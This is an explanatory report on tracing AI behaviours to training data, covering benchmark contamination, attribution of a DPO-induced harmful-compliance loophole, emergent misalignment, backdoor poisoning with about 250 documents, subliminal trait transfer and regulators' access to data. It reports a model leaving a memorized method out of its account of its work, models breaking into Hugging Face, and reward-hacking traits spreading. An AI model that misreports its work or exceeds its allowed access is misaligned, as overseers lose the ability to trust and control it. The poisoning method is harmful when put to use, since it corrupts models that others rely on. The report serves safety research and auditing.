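Contamination was again a problem in Epoch AI's test of whether AI can do AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe asking models to invent a training method that beats a strong existing one. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not been exposed to the SDPO paper. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for training time, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

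Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up. Their training data probably included the paper, and both showed signs of memorizing its details. Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its account of the work did not mention SDPO, although Astra had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye believe that most of Astra's score came from memorization. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments.

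The evidence that both models had learned the method is fairly strong. It is less clear how much this helped, because Astra was also newer than Sol and might have done better even without the paper. Owen and Bye separately gave Fable 5 the paper's text, so that model's results can be compared with and without the answer. None of the models that had learned the method or been given the paper matched the original result. Searching the training data for the wording of Epoch AI's task would probably have missed the leak, because the models had learned the answer from a research paper published before the test.

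## Using traces for safety investigations and regulation

An investigator who suspects a leaked benchmark already knows which text to look for. A safety investigator usually has only a behaviour, such as a chatbot that has started helping with dangerous requests, and wants to know which training documents caused it. With the corpus and enough computing power, the investigator can run an experiment:

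1. Define the behaviour precisely enough to measure how often it occurs.
2. Rank the training documents by how much each one probably contributed.
3. Remove or alter the highest-ranked documents.
4. Retrain the model and measure the behaviour again.
5. Retrain once more after removing the same number of documents at random.

The last step is easy to skip, but training on less data can change a behaviour whichever documents are missing.

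### A model that complied when given a word limit

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* investigates a harmful behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion weights. The behaviour arose during direct preference optimization (DPO), a late stage of training. Each DPO example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but often complied if the request also set a 50-word limit.

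To rank the 378,000 DPO examples, the researchers used activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. They collected 150 harmful requests that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. For each request they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, and the average of these differences gave them a direction, b, for the behaviour. For each training example they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one, which gave a second direction, d. The example's score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

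score = (b · d) / (|b| × |d|)

In a model with only two activations, the vectors b = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3) would give a score of 24/25, or 0.96. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses the sign of d, so the score becomes −0.96. In the real data, the five highest-scoring examples were requests for crude, explicit or mocking material, with compliance labelled as preferred and refusal as rejected. These labels were reversed in the five lowest-scoring examples.

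The researchers then changed the data, repeated the DPO stage and tested each new model on 120 prompts from real conversations.

| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring examples | 63% |
| Exchange the preferred and rejected answers in those examples | 78% |
| Remove everything written by four of the 20 models that generated the data | 84% |

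Removing the 30,000 examples, about 8% of the data, did not hurt the model's mathematics or its ability to follow instructions. It also reduced the behaviour more than removing the same number of examples chosen at random, by a gradient-based method or by an AI judge. But when the researchers removed only a few examples, the gradient-based method and the judge did better.

Scoring all the examples cost about $30 in processor time, compared with $320 for the gradient-based method and $500 for the judge. The $30 doesn't include finding the direction. To do that, the researchers started with 8,000 prompts and had two versions of the model answer each one 100 times with the formatting instruction and 100 times without it, for a total of about 3.2 million answers.

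The largest reduction came from knowing which model had written each example. An outside auditor could repeat the test only if the developer had kept that information, which is a good reason to include it in signed training records.

### When removing documents changes little

An accurate ranking of training examples can still fail to show how to fix a model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and ranked the examples with EK-FAC, the approximate influence function. They then retrained the model 12 times for each change to the data, with different random seeds and data orders.

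| Examples removed | Share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | barely changed |
| The 20% ranked most influential | about 40% |
| The 20% ranked least influential | almost 55% |

The ranking was clearly informative, since the two selected groups had opposite effects. But removing a fifth of the data, chosen as well as possible, left most of the misalignment in place. Training on a random 5% of the examples made the model slightly more misaligned than training on all of them. An investigator who removed the top-ranked examples and saw only a small drop in misalignment might conclude that the dataset was mostly harmless, even though almost any part of it would have caused the misalignment.

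Picking out harmful text is also a different task from finding influential text. In a mixture of good and bad advice, the safety classifier WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, while EK-FAC reached only 0.9171. Yet filtering the data by EK-FAC worked at least as well as filtering by WildGuard. The most influential examples also differed between model families and sizes, so an auditor can't rank the data on an open model and assume the ranking holds for a closed one.

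Filtering had no effect on some other behaviours. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove ordinary chatbot habits from Olmo 3, such as telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the fine-tuning documents contained the relevant words, but removing the 10% of documents picked by any of several attribution methods did not make the phrase less common. For most behaviours, no method did better than random removal. The methods were not simply broken, because they had worked on a test set with deliberately planted bad examples.

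Most of these habits also appeared when the researchers trained the model only on coding problems. It seems likely that the model had learned them in earlier training and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant would bring them out. If so, the researchers were searching data from the wrong stage of training.

Sometimes the cause of a model's behavior is a reward signal rather than a training document. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their answers. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward signal it had used to train this personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures.

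OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Searching that data alone would have been misleading, because developers reuse models' answers as training data, and the goblins there could be a result of the habit as well as a cause. Even with full access, OpenAI identified the reward signal only after GPT-5.5 had started training, and had to suppress the habit with an instruction in the prompt. It removed the signal and filtered the data for later training. It did not report a controlled comparison, so its evidence is weaker than Goodfire's.

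Anthropic also found in 2025 that particular datasets had caused Claude to present details from fictional stories about misaligned AI as real, according to *Where do LLM values come from*.

### Concept Influence

An ordinary influence function measures a document's effect on one chosen answer, much of which may be unrelated to the behaviour under investigation. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a fine-tuned model whose advice on violent revenge also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. When they grouped the training examples that the ordinary method ranked as most influential, the topics included legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

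Their method, from the safety research group FAR.AI and its collaborators, measures a document's effect on a concept instead. The concept is a direction v in the model's activations, for example one along which malicious answers score high and ordinary answers score low. If a(x) stands for the activations on a text x, the strength of the concept is:

c(x) = v · a(x)

The influence function stays the same except that c replaces the loss on the answer:

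change in c ≈ ε × ( −∇cᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) )

Here z is a training document, L(z) is its loss and H is the Hessian, as before. For the revenge answer, this version picked out training examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Concept Influence is as slow as an ordinary influence function, because it still needs a gradient for every document and an approximate Hessian. Kowal and colleagues show that two much simpler scores are rough approximations of it. They first drop the Hessian, and then ignore how differently the weights act on the test prompt and the training document. What remains depends on how far training on the document would push the activations along v, and one can estimate this push by comparing the training answer with the answer the model would have given anyway:

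- Projection Difference = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]
- Vector Filter = v · a(training answer)

Vector Filter is faster because the model doesn't have to write its own answer to each prompt, but the rankings can be misleading without that answer for comparison. Suppose one training answer scores 5 on the concept, and the model's own answer to the same prompt would score 4. Another training answer scores 3, and the model's own answer to that prompt would score −2. Vector Filter ranks the first training answer higher, although the second would change the model far more.

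| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | about 1 |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds | 8.2 times |
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds | 20.4 times |

The advertised speedup of more than 20 times applies only to Vector Filter. But the times for the two slow methods leave out approximating the inverse Hessian, so the real difference is larger.

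The team tested the methods on four datasets, each made up of half harmless and half bad examples. The bad examples were extreme opinions in one dataset, and bad medical advice, insecure code and mathematical mistakes in the others. The team fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion weights, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained, and had another model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were. Concept Influence gave the best results on every dataset. Training on the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples could produce a model rated more evil than training on all of them. With insecure code, the evil score rose from about 1 to about 10 out of 100.

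The simple scores did well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice, but were unreliable when it did not. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the mathematical mistakes that made a model more evil. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because investigators most need help when the cause looks nothing like the behaviour.

The team also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised a model's score on a conversation test from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest produced the same conversation score, with an evil score of 0.8. This is a good result for choosing training data, but there was little evil to remove, so it doesn't show how well the method would work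 on a dangerous model.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

All these investigations started with a behaviour that someone had noticed, but a backdoor stays hidden until a prompt contains its trigger, a phrase that sets off the bad behaviour. Attackers can plant a backdoor by publishing documents on the web for developers to collect, a method known as data poisoning.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but it did not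 work with only 100 documents. These results contradict the earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have protected the largest models.

For the largest models, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If documents in that corpus averaged 1,000 tokens, it would contain about 260 million of them, and an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one that was poisoned.

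Testing documents one at a time would not help much either, because removing any one document would probably change nothing, as with removing one of forty copies of a news report.

Every poisoned document in the main experiment contained the trigger, so anyone who knew the trigger could find all of them with an exact-word search of the corpus. Kowal and colleagues report that they could find trigger-planting training data without knowing the backdoor in advance, by looking at which internal features the data activated.

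Making a model output gibberish is a mild harm, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Another backdoor made a model switch to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. Nobody has published a test of whether 250 documents would be enough to plant a more dangerous behaviour in a frontier model during pretraining.

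### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Poisoned documents contain something odd, but in subliminal learning a model acquires a trait from data with no visible sign of it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud and others instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often.

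Searching those lists for cats, by word or by meaning, would find nothing. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes work that did find a trace, in the few positions where teachers with different traits would have picked different numbers. Hiding these positions during training mostly removed the effect. But to identify them, an investigator would have to know which model was the teacher and run it.

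Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues found the effect only when they trained a small set of added weights, a common shortcut known as LoRA, not when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the wording of the prompt. In one test, a student model that normally mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time did so 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in its training and 12.9% of the time without it.

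In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did produce the effect when training whole models. They also tested whether the teacher and student have to be the same model. The table shows how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and the median increase in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median increase, in percentage points |
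|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The increases are medians over successful runs only, so a typical pair from different families showed no clear effect. The models were also small, mostly with 160 million weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested larger models and found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. The main concern is therefore data written by a model closely related to the one being trained. This is common because developers often use one version of a model to write training data for the next.

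Traits other than animal preferences can also transfer this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack in a test environment both transferred, although the results were sensitive to the exact setup.

A record of which model wrote the data would help an investigator more here than the data itself. The student's weights can also help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identified hidden traits from how the weights changed during fine-tuning, without looking at the training data.

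Developers also screen training data for harmful content before using it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that data can pass such a screen and still make a model misaligned, so screening the data can't replace testing the trained model.

### What overseers can obtain

Everyone who ran these experiments had the training data. The public and most regulators get much less.

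The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, developers report the size of the data in broad ranges, name large public datasets, and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected from them. Smaller companies can list fewer domains, and developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets.

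California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. The summary must cover where the datasets came from or who owns them, roughly how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, and whether they include copyrighted, licensed, personal or synthetic material. The law sets no penalty of its own.

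Neither summary contains nearly enough information to trace one output. In the flood example, if the newspaper's website were large enough to make the EU list, the summary would show that the developer had collected something from it. It would not show whether this included the flood report, whether the report was kept after filtering, or whether the chatbot learned its paragraph from a reprint on a smaller site. To test whether the report influenced the paragraph, an investigator would also need the training code, the order of the data and saved versions of the model.

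The same gap exists for safety. A list of domains would not have revealed the mislabelled DPO examples in OLMo 2, because those examples came from other AI models rather than the web. The EU template asks developers to describe their synthetic data but does not ask them to publish it.

European regulators can ask for more information than the public sees. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers that the Commission's AI Office gained over these models on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate models and obtain access to them under Article 92, and order corrective measures under Article 93. Companies' staff and partners can report violations confidentially. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*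 (Stan, 2026).

With access to a model but not its training data, the AI Office could measure a harmful behaviour and try to extract memorized text, but it could not rank the training documents or retrain the model without them. It would have to use its information powers to get the data, and would need staff who could work with it. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July.

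Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026. Some politicians want the office to act more forcefully. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, then complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

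In the United States, oversight of this kind is mostly voluntary. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under a voluntary accord with the White House.

Outside reviewers can have very little access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced fuller access for independent evaluators. Reviewers who see only a developer's report can check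 its reasoning, but they cannot check whether the training data supports it.

### How much access auditors should have

Developers object to disclosure mainly because they consider their choice of data a trade secret. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025 on this ground, although the law requires only a summary. Disclosure can also expose a company to copyright suits. Both concerns are stronger reasons to withhold a corpus from competitors and the public than from an auditor bound to secrecy. OpenAI has already let opposing lawyers search its training data under secrecy terms.

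Privacy is a more difficult objection. A web corpus contains personal information about people who never agreed to its use, and fine-tuning data may include users' private conversations. If auditors held a full copy of the data, it could leak from them too. Reuel and colleagues list giving outside parties access to datasets while protecting privacy as an unsolved technical problem, and warn that broad access to AI systems can conflict with keeping them secure.

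Authors and publishers need a different kind of access from safety auditors because they want to know whether a developer used particular works, which a summary by domain doesn't show. In the New York case against OpenAI, the publishers had to search the data itself. A search service could answer many of these questions without the developer releasing the corpus. The rights holder would submit a work, and an independent auditor would search for it under a published rule for what counts as a match. The developer would not have to reveal anything else, though it might well object to helping people build a case against it.

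A list of the works used in training is of little use to a safety auditor, who needs to choose the behaviour to investigate, rank the training examples by their estimated influence on it, and have the developer retrain the model with and without the suspected examples. The data can stay on the developer's computers, but the auditor needs assurance that the developer ran the tests on the real data. Verified training records would help provide that assurance.

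The cost of tracing depends mostly on which stage of training is being investigated. Goodfire could score a whole DPO dataset for tens or hundreds of dollars, and repeating a late stage of training takes far less computing than pretraining. Retraining a 32-billion-weight model from scratch would cost millions of dollars for each group of documents tested. Starting with the post-training data therefore makes sense. It is a tiny part of the corpus, and for OLMo 2 it contained the likely causes of both the model's false cutoff date and its compliance with harmful requests.

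Developers may resist opening their post-training data more than their web data, because post-training examples are expensive to produce and reveal more about how a company shapes its models. An audit of post-training data would also miss poisoned web pages from pretraining. A searchable index of the whole corpus is more useful for finding those, since an auditor can look up a suspicious trigger as soon as someone reports one.
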